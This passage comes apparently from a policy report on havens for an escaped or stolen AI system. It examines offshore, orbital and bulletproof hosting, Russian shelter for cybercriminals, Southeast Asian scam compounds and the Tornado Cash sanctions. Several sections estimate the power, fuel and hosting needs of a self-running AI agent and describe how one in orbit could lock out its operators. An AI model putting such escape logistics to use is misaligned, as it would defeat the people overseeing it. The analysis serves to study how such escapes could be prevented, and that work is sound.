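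### Whether HavenCo failed from too little law

Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo "failed not from too much law, but too little," whereas many writers treat it as a contest between the internet and governments, which the governments won. In his account, the company had to deal with three kinds of law. It wanted to defeat the national laws that restricted its customers, but it needed international law to treat Sealand as a state, so that Britain would stay away, and Sealand's own law to protect it from the Bates family.

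Sealand had no institutions that could provide this last protection. Its constitution gave the prince final legislative, executive and judicial power, and at most a handful of people lived on the platform. After a German lawyer took part in a failed coup in 1978, Roy Bates held him prisoner and considered executing him, although the constitution at the time banned the death penalty. HavenCo dismissed the danger of a broken contract in its business plan, reasoning that once it had occupied the platform, "we will control Sealand."

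HavenCo had no practical recourse to outside courts either. Lackey could have sued in England, but if an English court had agreed to hear the case, it would have shown that Sealand was subject to English law, leaving HavenCo with nothing to sell. A company that chooses a host because outside courts cannot reach it also loses their protection if the host cheats it.

Grimmelmann's argument explains very well why Lackey lost his money, but it explains less well why HavenCo had only ten customers. The lack of customers seems to have come first, since the outages and empty server rooms preceded the takeover, and the quarrel was partly about payments that HavenCo had planned to make from profits it never earned. With an honest host, Lackey would have kept his computers and his shares, but the company would still have been failing.

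The weak demand had several causes, and Grimmelmann describes most of them himself:

- HavenCo could not protect a company that did business on land. If an American court orders an American company to produce its email, the directors can go to jail for refusing, wherever the server is.
- Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month, and Lackey put its prices at about ten times those of similar hosting on land.
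- Customers could usually find a country where their business was legal. European servers hosted the gambling sites that America restricted, and American ones hosted the hate speech that Europe banned. The Tibetan government in exile, the only customer HavenCo had publicly confirmed, later moved to a company in Arkansas.
- Casinos needed banks to take payments, which usually meant setting up a company on land. Once they had done that, they tended to rent servers there too.
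- Criminals could rent a server with a stolen credit card.

The film-streaming proposal also fits the older explanation better than Grimmelmann's. A paying customer offered exactly the kind of business HavenCo was created for, and Sealand refused it out of fear of Britain and the United States, without either country having to act. A data haven needs a host that is neither dangerous to rely on, as Sealand was because it lacked law, nor timid, as it was because it was weaker than its neighbours.

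HavenCo's legal protection was doubtful from the start, because Britain had extended its territorial sea past Sealand 13 years earlier. The founders knew this and told investors that they could fall back on running an ordinary British data centre. They also relied on Britain for defence. Sealand's chief of security said in 2001 that the British government would never allow a foreign power to take the platform. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter rescued the only man on board.

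### Data centres that float

Del Complex was an art project by Sterling Crispin, an American artist and software developer, that was presented as a company. In October 2023 it announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a fleet of barges in international waters that would let AI developers avoid regulation. Each barge was supposed to carry more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and be a sovereign state. Some news sites reported the plan as real.

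The best-known projects to put data centres on or under water stay close to land. Nautilus Data Technologies built a data centre on a barge in the port of Stockton, California, where river water cools the servers. From 2018 to 2020 Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel cylinder on the seabed off Orkney, connected to the shore by cable. In 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines announced plans to turn an old ship into a data centre moored in port, due to open in 2027. A Google patent from 2009 describes wave-powered server ships that could be anchored three to seven miles out, inside most countries' territorial waters. These companies want cheap cooling or a site they can build on quickly, and they don't appear to be trying to leave any country's jurisdiction.

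A platform fixed to the seabed would have to be more than 200 nautical miles from the coast to avoid the coastal state's law, because the Law of the Sea Convention gives that state exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands within that distance. A ship can go further out, but its flag state can still order it to stop.

The imaginary barge would be harder to run far from shore. Its 10,000 chips would need roughly 13 megawatts, not counting cooling. A ship's diesel engine burns about 200 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so the barge would use more than 60 tons a day. It would need regular visits from a tanker whose owner, insurer and fuel supplier would all be based on land, and a law like Britain's 1967 Act could apply to each of them.

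A single escaped AI system could run on much less. One server with eight H100 chips can run a fairly large model on about 10 kilowatts, which a yacht's generator could supply with about 70 litres of diesel a day. The yacht would be hard to pick out among thousands of others. But somebody would have to sail it, refuel it and replace parts ruined by salt air, and its satellite provider could disconnect it remotely. The same server in a rented garage would have a cheaper connection and no risk of being lost at sea.

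### Data centres in orbit

Companies have also started to put AI chips in space, where some orbits get nearly constant sunlight and there is no local opposition to construction. In May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space and its partners launched 12 satellites with AI processors, the first of a planned 2,800. That November the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite of about 60 kilograms carrying an H100 chip, which it used to run a small language model. Axiom Space, another American company, launched two data-centre nodes in January 2026. That month SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

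The machines launched into space by early 2026 were tiny compared with data centres on the ground. For comparison, the International Space Station's original solar panels produce at most about 120 kilowatts, enough for about a dozen eight-chip servers if the station used no power for anything else. The servers would also need large radiators, because space has no air or water to carry heat away.

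No state may claim territory in space, but under article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registered a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI also requires states to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. Starcloud's chip therefore remains under American jurisdiction in orbit.

Jurisdiction over a satellite depends on where it is registered, as it does for ships, and this could invite flags of convenience. Small countries have already sought orbital positions and frequencies for satellite companies to use. In the late 1980s Tonga claimed 16 positions in the orbit used by communications satellites, far more than it needed, and later leased out some of the ones it received. In 2021 Rwanda applied to the ITU for frequencies for more than 300,000 satellites, a plan linked to a start-up founded by an American entrepreneur.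 Positions and frequencies are separate from the registration that determines jurisdiction, but a permissive country could offer all three.

A state takes on more risk by registering a satellite than by registering a ship, though. A state that launches a satellite, arranges its launch or provides the territory or facility is a launching state, and only a launching state may register the satellite. Launching states must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault, whereas a flag state normally pays nothing when one of its tankers spills oil. If a Tongan company launched from Florida, the United States would be a launching state too, and would have good reason to ask what was on board.

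An escaped AI system would gain one advantage in orbit, where police could not reach the hardware to unplug it and solar panels would supply power for years. If the system locked the operator out of the controls, the registering state might be unable to stop it without shooting down the satellite, which would scatter debris that endangers other satellites.

The system would still have to communicate with the ground to earn money or do much harm. Its signals would pass through ground stations or another company's relay satellites, whose owners need government licences and could refuse the traffic. Nobody could replace a failed chip, and satellites in low orbits slowly fall unless they have fuel to stay up. To last much longer than its first satellite, the system would need to move to another, and only a few companies and governments can launch one.

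## Bulletproof hosting and states that shelter cybercriminals

HavenCo refused spammers and hackers, and it ended up with about ten customers. Other companies, known as bulletproof hosts, serve the people it turned away. They operate on land, rent out servers, and promise to ignore complaints and police requests. Virtualine, one of the busiest of these hosts in 2026, offered its services on crime forums for "all illegal/black hat activities", according to *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026).

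Bulletproof hosts make money by ignoring complaints from victims and the police about the websites they host. An ordinary hosting company usually takes a fraudulent website offline after such a complaint to avoid trouble. Because bulletproof hosts control no territory and cannot change the law, they depend on suppliers that tolerate or overlook what they do, or on a government that leaves them alone. Bulletproof hosting is the existing market closest to what an escaped AI system would need.

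### Seven years of MaxiDed's accounts

In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host registered in the Caribbean state of Dominica. They arrested two men and seized the company's database. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses that database to reconstruct the business from 2011 onwards.

MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers from ordinary hosting companies, and it kept 20 percent of each sale. It had no network of its own, and the servers came from 394 upstream companies. Fifteen of these supplied half the servers sold for abusive purposes, but the merchants could have moved to the hundreds of others if those fifteen had cut them off.

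Customers paid little extra for permission to break the rules. The median physical server cost $146 a month if the seller allowed abuse and $95 if not. For a virtual server, which shares a machine with others, the prices were $35 and $25. Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the upstream company shut the server down, which happened to between 15 and 23 percent of servers, depending on the type of abuse. Noroozian and colleagues therefore doubt that "bulletproof" is the right word for a service that mostly sold cheap, disposable machines.

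MaxiDed took in $3.4 million from 6,782 paying customers over seven years, or about $500 each. Its profit was roughly $280,000 before staff and rent. The figure was low partly because the owners also ran a file-sharing site, DepFile, which used MaxiDed's servers and left about $400,000 in bills unpaid. DepFile, a major distributor of child sexual abuse material, made $4.4 million. Had it paid those bills, MaxiDed's profit would still have been only about $680,000.

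The company sold only about a fifth of its server packages that allowed abuse, so its business was limited by demand rather than by the supply of servers. Its margins were so thin that a modest increase in costs might have ruined it. This evidence comes from one company's accounts, which end in 2018. Ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, have since become much richer customers.

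### Disconnections, raids and sanctions

Some older hosts were easier to cut off because they ran their own networks. McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, housed the machines that controlled several of the largest botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam. On November 11, 2008, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet dropped it without a court order after Brian Krebs, a Washington Post reporter, showed them evidence of what it hosted.

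Google's figures showed spam falling by about 70 percent after McColo was disconnected. Four days later, McColo briefly got back online through another provider, long enough for one botnet's operators to move their control servers to Russia. By the second half of March 2009, spam had returned to its old level. If it recovered at a steady rate, the disconnection prevented about six weeks' worth of spam. That was a large benefit for the effort of two phone calls, but the spammers continued to operate after losing McColo as a host.

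Police spent almost five years investigating CyberBunker, a bulletproof host that operated from a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, in western Germany. Its Dutch owner had run a similar business from a bunker in the Netherlands. In September 2019, more than 600 officers took part in a raid and seized hundreds of servers. The host did not reopen. In 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organisation and sentenced the owner to five years and nine months in prison.

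The court acquitted CyberBunker's operators, however, of helping with their customers' roughly 249,000 offences, because prosecutors had not proved that they knew about the individual crimes. No before-and-after figure for CyberBunker is as clear as the one for spam. Its customers included online drug markets, which could look for another host, and infected computers were still trying to contact the bunker's old addresses months after the raid.

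A raid like that needs the cooperation of the state where it takes place. Western governments instead imposed financial sanctions on companies based in Russia, freezing the companies' assets and forbidding their own citizens to deal with them. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a host in the Siberian city of Barnaul that had served the ransomware group LockBit. Western police could not reach Barnaul, but Zservers kept much of its equipment elsewhere, and the next day Dutch police announced that they had seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam.

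The United States next sanctioned Aeza, a host in St Petersburg, in July 2025. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* lists among Aeza's customers several groups that steal passwords, some of which had targeted American defence contractors. Within weeks of the sanctions, Aeza began moving its internet addresses to a company called Hypercore. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as well that November, so using a new company gave Aeza about four extra months.

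The November sanctions also covered Media Land, another St Petersburg host, which had served LockBit and other ransomware groups. Krebs on Security's *Meet the World’s Biggest ‘Bulletproof’ Hoster* (2019) had already described its director, under his alias Yalishanda, as a veteran of at least a decade in the business. An American grand jury indicted him and two colleagues in December 2024 over attacks that cost victims more than $62 million, but prosecutors kept the charges secret until July 2026. They often do this in the hope that a suspect will travel to a country that would arrest him.

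Media Land's infrastructure extended to China, the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *US Charges Russian Individuals and Firms for Running Cybercrime Services*. Like Zservers, it sheltered its managers in Russia but kept some machines in countries with cooperative police.

The campaign widened in 2026. In May, European police took down the infrastructure of First VPN, a service that hid the locations of ransomware groups. The United States sanctioned First VPN in July. In October, the FBI seized Virtualine's main web address. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the year's known criminal payments to the bulletproof hosts tracked by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. But TRM warned that the seizure did not show that the operator had stopped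 work or that customers had lost their servers.

### What Russia expects in return

Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens but not prosecuting them at home. Russian authorities mostly leave ransomware groups alone on unwritten terms, which outsiders have to infer from who gets arrested. The clearest term is that the groups must spare victims in Russia and friendly neighbouring countries. Many ransomware programs check a computer's language settings and stop if they find Russian.

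The authorities may also ask for favours. British police say that Russian intelligence tasked Evil Corp, a Moscow crime group, with spying on NATO countries. They also say that its leader's father-in-law, a former security service officer, used his connections to protect the group. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026), a report from the London think tank Chatham House, describes a range of relationships. At one end are groups that carry out tasks for the intelligence services, and at the other are companies, including bulletproof hosts, that sell to anyone for profit or out of sympathy. This variety helps Russia deny responsibility.

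Russia has shown it can withdraw the protection. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the eastern United States, and President Biden pressed President Putin to act against ransomware groups. On January 14, 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, raided 25 addresses and detained 14 suspected members of the group REvil. The FSB said it had acted at the request of the United States and had seized more than 426 million roubles and 20 luxury cars.

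Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks after the FSB arrested members of REvil, and cooperation collapsed. Eight of the men stayed in custody for long periods, although people often suggest the detentions were brief. A court sentenced four of them in October 2024 to between four and a half and six years in prison, and another court released the other four in June 2025 because they had already served their time. But no comparable series of raids followed, and REvil had gone offline before the arrests, so Russia gave up very little.

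Russia seems to have let Aeza serve criminals who robbed Americans, but not host a market that sold drugs to Russians. By the time the United States sanctioned the company, Russian police had already arrested its chief executive and general director for hosting BlackSprut, a Russian online drug market. Virtualine may have run a similar risk, since Kapko reports that almost 44 percent of the direct payments it received in 2026 came from a Russian drug market.

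### Scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia

The scam compounds of Southeast Asia need a place to house people as well as computers. Workers in guarded buildings befriend strangers online and persuade them to put money into fake investments. Criminals lured many of the workers with false job offers and will not let them leave. The United Nations estimated in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia might be in this position.

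In Myanmar, much of the protection comes from militias. The compounds around Myawaddy, on the Thai border, were built on land controlled by the Karen Border Guard Force, an army-allied militia that profits from the compounds. In Cambodia, owners have relied more on political connections. Chen Zhi, whose Prince Group allegedly ran forced-labour compounds there, had advised two prime ministers. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that most of the Cambodian compounds it had identified either escaped police investigation or kept operating after police came.

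China got results against scam operations in Myanmar when it decided that its own citizens had lost too much. In late 2023 it issued arrest warrants for members of the four families that ran the scam business in Kokang, a region of Myanmar on the Chinese border, and it appears to have tolerated a rebel offensive there. Myanmar's authorities handed over about 41,000 suspects that year, and in September 2025 a Chinese court sentenced 11 members of one family's syndicate to death. But the scam trade around Myawaddy, far to the south, continued.

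In February 2025, after the kidnapping of a Chinese actor had frightened tourists, Thailand tried to cut off supplies to scam compounds in several Myanmar border towns by ending sales of electricity, fuel and internet service to the towns. Militias then released about 7,000 people from the compounds, which switched to generators and to Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service. Photographs showed dozens of Starlink dishes on a single roof. Starlink had no licence in Myanmar, but from July to the start of October it was the country's largest internet provider in the rankings of APNIC, the regional registry for internet addresses.

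On October 20, 2025, Myanmar's army announced a raid on KK Park, one of the best-known scam compounds. Two days later SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres. More than 1,500 people had fled across the river to Thailand by the end of the month. The raid and the cut-off happened too close together for their effects to be separated, and the number of disabled terminals does not measure how much victims' losses fell. Other compounds soon began recruiting workers who had left KK Park.

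It is encouraging that, in the Starlink case, a single company could disconnect sites without the militia's permission, in territory where no foreign police force could go. But it was slow to do so, since the switch to Starlink was already visible months earlier.

Cambodia came under pressure from several countries. In October 2025 the United States charged Chen with fraud and money laundering and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin, while Britain froze his London properties. South Korea sent a delegation after criminals tortured a Korean student to death. Chen's connections had protected him for years, but sheltering him now did Cambodia more harm than good, and in January 2026 it arrested him and sent him to China.

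### Treaties that need a willing host

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, is the main treaty on cooperation against cybercrime. Its roughly 80 parties must criminalize hacking and computer fraud, preserve electronic evidence quickly when another party asks, and run a 24-hour contact point. Russia, China, Myanmar and Cambodia have not joined.

Russia wanted a different treaty and persuaded the United Nations to negotiate one. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on October 25, 2025. More than 60 states signed at the ceremony, including Russia and China, but the United States did not. States can sign until the end of 2026. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it, which is a separate step from signing.

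Under the convention, a state that refuses to extradite someone only because he is its citizen must pass the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting state asks, but Russia could do this without convicting anyone.

Human rights groups such as Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the treaty covers far more than cybercrime. Its parties must help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Some governments impose such sentences for criticising the ruler or for gay sex, and they could request data on exiles. Supporters answer that a state may refuse a request if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnicity. Critics reply that an exile's safety then depends on the government that receives the request.

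The critics have a point, but the same discretion limits what the convention can do about havens. Like older legal assistance treaties, it also lets a state refuse requests on security grounds. Narrowing those exceptions would expose more dissidents, and a government that shelters criminals could still find a reason to delay. Both treaties work best between countries that already want to cooperate. Because both cover hacking, they would help with a stolen model in a country whose police otherwise lacked a legal basis to act.

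### Rebuilding after a takedown

Hakmeh and colleagues studied Russia's cyber proxies, the groups and companies that act for or alongside the Russian state, mainly from 2022 to 2024. They found that indictments, sanctions and police hacking brought real but temporary gains. Groups often came back quickly under a new name or moved to another kind of crime, because governments frequently left their hosting companies, payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges untouched. The report recommends acting against these suppliers at the same time as the groups.

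The recommendation makes sense, although Aeza shows that suppliers can rebuild too. The delay may still be worthwhile, because every month a group is offline spares people it would otherwise have attacked. Wilde and Landi (2024), in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, interviewed Europeans who had helped take down Emotet, a botnet that spread other criminals' malware. The interviewees had expected Emotet to return within months and considered it a success that it took almost a year.

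The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on August 12, creates a programme in which vetted American firms may break into the computers of foreign criminal groups to spy on them or to disrupt and destroy their systems. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must coordinate and approve each operation in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The departments may require each firm to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

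The programme does not let a hacked company retaliate on its own. Roberto Baldoni, who founded Italy's national cybersecurity agency, welcomes this arrangement in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, because it draws on the skill of private firms but leaves the government in charge.

*The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back*, an essay by the former head of a company that tested governments' defences by attacking them, makes several objections:

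- The programme may target any foreign group that is not part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. This includes groups that work for a government part of the time, so an operation against criminals could become a dispute between states.
- Washington stresses its complete control over the firms, which makes it easier for other countries to hold it responsible for what they do.
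- The rules tell a firm to stop if it hits an American computer by mistake, but they promise no warning or compensation to a foreign bystander.
- Cutting a scam compound's connection may hurt the captive workers before it hurts the owners.
- Foreign response teams may share less information with American firms that could use it for an attack.

The last objection looks the most serious because, according to the essay, most successful takedowns depend on this kind of informal help. A foreign hosting company may remove a criminal server within hours because it trusts the researcher who asks. The essay also makes a fair case for the other side. By the administration's count, Americans lost more than $20.8 billion to online fraud in 2025. Some governments leave requests for help unanswered for years, and others warn the suspect.

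CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the memorandum lacks details that its success will depend on. The memorandum's first status report is due in February 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

### A stolen model as a customer

Hosting a stolen model would be unusually lucrative for a bulletproof host. MaxiDed's revenue was about $460,000 a year, mostly from servers that rented for less than $200 a month. A server with eight advanced AI chips can cost more than $10,000 a month to rent, so one customer renting such a server might have increased MaxiDed's revenue by a quarter. But MaxiDed resold spare servers from ordinary hosting companies. Far fewer of those companies own AI servers than ordinary ones, and those that do have more reason to check who is using them.

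Baldoni points out that the company hosting an AI agent may be able to suspend it at once, and suggests that governments authorise such steps in advance. A bulletproof host could also suspend the agent, but its customers pay it not to, so someone would have to put pressure on its suppliers instead. The servers in Amsterdam show that this can work even when the host's managers are safe in their home country.

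A takedown might do more harm to a self-supporting agent than to a criminal gang. Emotet came back because people rebuilt it. If police switched off every running copy of an agent at once, its weights might survive on a disk somewhere, but the agent would stay offline unless a person or another program restarted it. But thieves who had kept a backup of the weights could start again elsewhere, as McColo's customers did.

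The American memorandum would also apply more clearly to people who steal a model than to a model that escapes on its own. It allows operations against a "foreign group" that commits crimes, which would cover a gang running a stolen model in St Petersburg, and probably the gang's hosting provider. An agent that had escaped from a laboratory in California and had no human partners might not count as a group, or as foreign.

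Russia's treatment of REvil and Aeza suggests that a state hosting an escaped AI system would expect it to leave the state's citizens alone. A gang can easily follow that rule, but an AI agent might not, especially if it could not tell where its victims lived. A government that saw its own hospitals under attack would have good reason to help shut the system down.

A government might treat a stolen AI model that remained under human control differently from ransomware. Ransomware is of limited use to an intelligence service that already has good hackers. A leading AI model could be worth far more to a state that could not build one, and foreign pressure that would persuade the state to hand over a few criminals might not persuade it to hand over the model's weights. The state could even arrest the thieves, present the arrests as a favour to the United States, and keep a copy of the weights.

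## Tornado Cash and programs that no one operates

Police can stop a criminal web host by arresting its managers, seizing its servers or persuading its suppliers to drop it. Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, has no servers of its own, and nobody can switch off its central part. Governments still tried to stop it, and the results are unusually easy to study because there is a public record of every deposit and withdrawal.

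Tornado Cash runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared ledger, of which thousands of independent computers keep identical copies. Ethereum records payments in its own currency, ether, and stores programs called smart contracts. When a user sends a contract money or an instruction, all these computers run the same code and record the same result. Some contracts have a manager who can change them, but nobody can change or delete an immutable contract, or ever regain the power to do so.

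Anyone who knows a person's Ethereum address can see what it holds and whom that person pays from it. Tornado Cash hides the source of a payment by using pools that each take deposits of a single size, such as 1 or 100 ether. A depositor gets a secret key, which can later be used to withdraw the same amount to a new address. If a pool holds only one deposit, an observer can tell whose money came out, but if it holds deposits from 1,000 people, a guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right.

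Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other contributors put the first Tornado Cash contracts on Ethereum in 2019. At first they could still change the pools, but they gave up that power in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, according to *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), an American appeals court's opinion. They kept developing other parts, including a website that made the pools easy to use.

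### Sanctions against code

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which prohibited Americans from dealing with it. The listing covered the website and 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of them immutable. The Treasury said in *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) that more than $7 billion had been laundered through the program, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. The $7 billion seems to include nearly all the money that had passed through it, legal or not. A Dutch court later attributed about $2.2 billion to crime.

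Six users sued the Treasury, and a federal judge in Texas ruled against them in August 2023. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision on November 26, 2024. The 1977 law behind the sanctions lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The appeals court held that the immutable contracts are not property, because nobody can own or control them or keep others from using them. The Texas judge had compared them to vending machines, which also carry out transactions by themselves. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains that the appeals court rejected the comparison because vending machines have owners.

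The ruling was fairly narrow. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* points out that the court treated changeable contracts differently from unchangeable ones and left open whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an entity. The judges also suggested that Congress might update the law. They objected to the wording of a 1970s statute, and a legislature that wanted to ban dealings with ownerless software could write a new one.

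The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. It then told the Texas court that the case was moot. The users still wanted a judgment, because without one the Treasury could have listed the program again. The court gave them one in April. Semenov stayed on the list, as DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* notes.

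### What happened to the pools

The sanctions had already been in force for more than two years, and they had cut the program's use sharply. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined every transaction with the ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. They compared weekly averages before and after the announcement:

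| Weekly average | Before sanctions | After sanctions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The main websites went offline, so users had to find another way to reach the contracts, and some large cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transactions with the listed addresses. The study has no similar unsanctioned service as a comparison, and the whole cryptocurrency market was weak in 2022. But activity fell so abruptly after the announcement that the sanctions were almost certainly the main cause. The figures do not show how many Americans obeyed, because the ledger does not record where users live and many foreigners could legally keep using the service.

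The amount of money in the pools recovered better than the number of transactions. Many users withdrew their money at first, but deposits later built up again. On average, the three smaller pools held more after the sanctions than before, while the 100-ether pool, which contains most of the money, held about 4,300 ether less. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Tornado Cash still worked as a privacy tool.

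That seems right, but the comparison overstates the recovery. The average from before the sanctions includes the program's first months, when the pools had not had much time to fill. And because users made more withdrawals than deposits in an average week after the announcement, the pools together probably contained fewer deposits at the end of 2023 than on the day of the sanctions. People hiding small sums lost little privacy, but the 100-ether pool shrank, and a thief with 50,000 ether needs that pool to hold many deposits.

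### The companies that assemble the ledger

An Ethereum transaction takes effect only when someone adds it to the ledger, in a batch called a block. Specialised companies called builders choose which transactions go into a block. A proposer, which the network picks at random for each turn, then usually takes the block that pays it most. Builders can leave out Tornado Cash transactions. Proposers cannot see a block's contents before choosing it, but they know who built it and can avoid builders that include such transactions.

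For a year after the announcement, builders as a group did not censor Tornado Cash. The share of blocks with its transactions rose, though it stayed at around 1 percent. The Texas judge ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, and by the end of that month, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had stopped including the transactions. Among the 12 large builders in the study, Titan Builder handled nearly all the transactions that were still included. The timing suggests that many builders had been waiting to find out whether the sanctions were legal, although the fall in the overall share of blocks with these transactions is only borderline statistically significant.

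Proposers did not change their behaviour. The two largest, which proposed 40 percent of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some others never did. Proposers earned up to 23 percent less in fees from blocks with these transactions, so Brownworth and colleagues infer that they accepted them for philosophical reasons. I am less sure, because taking whatever block the software ranks highest requires no effort or philosophical commitment, and a proposer might well not have known or cared that one transaction among a hundred or more was on a sanctions list.

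The study describes Ethereum's resistance to censorship as fragile because it came to rely on one builder, but a builder that refuses a transaction only delays it. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if 10 percent of blocks accept Tornado Cash transactions, users wait about two minutes on average. If only 1 percent do, they wait about 20 minutes, which is still quicker than most bank transfers.

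To stop the program completely, most of the network would have to reject any block containing its transactions, no matter who built it. Ethereum's rules would allow this, but it could split the ledger into two rival versions. The study found no sign that anyone had tried, and all of the roughly 7,500 computers that kept copies of the ledger continued to accept these blocks.

### The cases against Storm and Pertsev

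Prosecutors also pursued the developers. Dutch police arrested Pertsev, a Russian living near Amsterdam, two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He left custody in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, the DeFi Education Fund's account of a 2026 panel discussion, reports that the appeal court had not yet set a date and that the moderator hoped for a hearing in 2027.

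Storm stood trial in New York in the summer of 2025. His lawyers argued that a tool with lawful and unlawful uses, like a hammer or an encrypted messaging app, is not criminal in itself. They also pointed to the developers' efforts to block some users. According to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), the jury deliberated for nearly a week and convicted Storm of conspiracy to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. It could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could try him again on both. American prosecutors have also charged Semenov, but he has not stood trial.

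### Whether developers should answer for the code

Pertsev told the Dutch court that he could not prevent abuse because nobody could change the pools. According to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, the court answered that he and his partners had designed them that way, and that if he had wanted the power to act against criminals, he should have built it in. The judges also relied on his knowledge of the abuse. He had discussed thefts in chat groups, including stolen ether going into Tornado Cash, and he kept improving the program until his arrest.

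This is a strong answer to the claim that he was helpless. If giving up control were a complete defence, anyone planning a criminal service could automate it, destroy the key and collect the profits. But the judgment is less convincing about which of his acts were criminal. *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak*, published on the Dutch criminal law site Bijzonder Strafrecht, quotes critics who object that the judgment does not adequately settle what he knew about particular transactions, when he knew it, or how this relates to what he did. The German court acquitted CyberBunker's operators of aiding their customers' crimes for lack of that kind of knowledge.

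Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, argues that the user decides whether a neutral tool serves good or bad ends, and that police do not raid a carmaker when a robber uses its car to get away. She also asks whether a developer must answer forever for code that nobody can change. But a carmaker does not usually keep providing a service to a robber after learning of the robbery. The Tornado Cash developers maintained a website that they could have altered or closed, and prosecutors say most users reached the service through it.

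The evidence for that last claim looks thin. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025) relays an observer's account of a preliminary hearing, where the defence said the claim rested on 123 records from one intermediary over one week. Users could also reach the pools without the website, so closing it would not have stopped a technically competent thief. Even so, it seems easier to justify punishing someone for continuing to run a service than for having once published a program.

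The free-speech argument applies most directly to publishing code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas, but that protection does not settle whether somebody may run a money-transmitting business with the code. After the 2022 sanctions, the code-sharing site GitHub took down the Tornado Cash code and restored it only after the Treasury explained that Americans could still publish, discuss and teach it. The users who sued the Treasury also made constitutional claims, but the Fifth Circuit decided the case on the statute alone.

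Ordinary people have good reason to use a mixer to protect their privacy. One plaintiff donated to Ukraine through Tornado Cash because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Another started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his home address. At the panel on Pertsev's case, Bota Jardemalie, a lawyer from Kazakhstan who has political asylum, said that authoritarian governments use Western financial rules against activists. If the Dutch court's $2.2 billion and the Treasury's $7 billion are both roughly right, over two thirds of the money had no known link to crime. Much of the use would then have been legitimate, even though the court said the program "suits criminal use". But honest customers' transactions also helped to hide a very large amount of stolen money.

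The American and Dutch rulings give developers opposite incentives. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the power to upgrade their code may expose it to sanctions, so the Fifth Circuit in effect rewards them for giving up control. The Dutch court treated giving up control as part of the crime. Someone who wanted to release a self-sovereign AI agent might take some comfort from the American ruling but ought to worry about the Dutch one. Neither ruling would shut the agent down, just as the Tornado Cash pools kept working while Pertsev was in jail.

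### Agents that borrow a blockchain's protection

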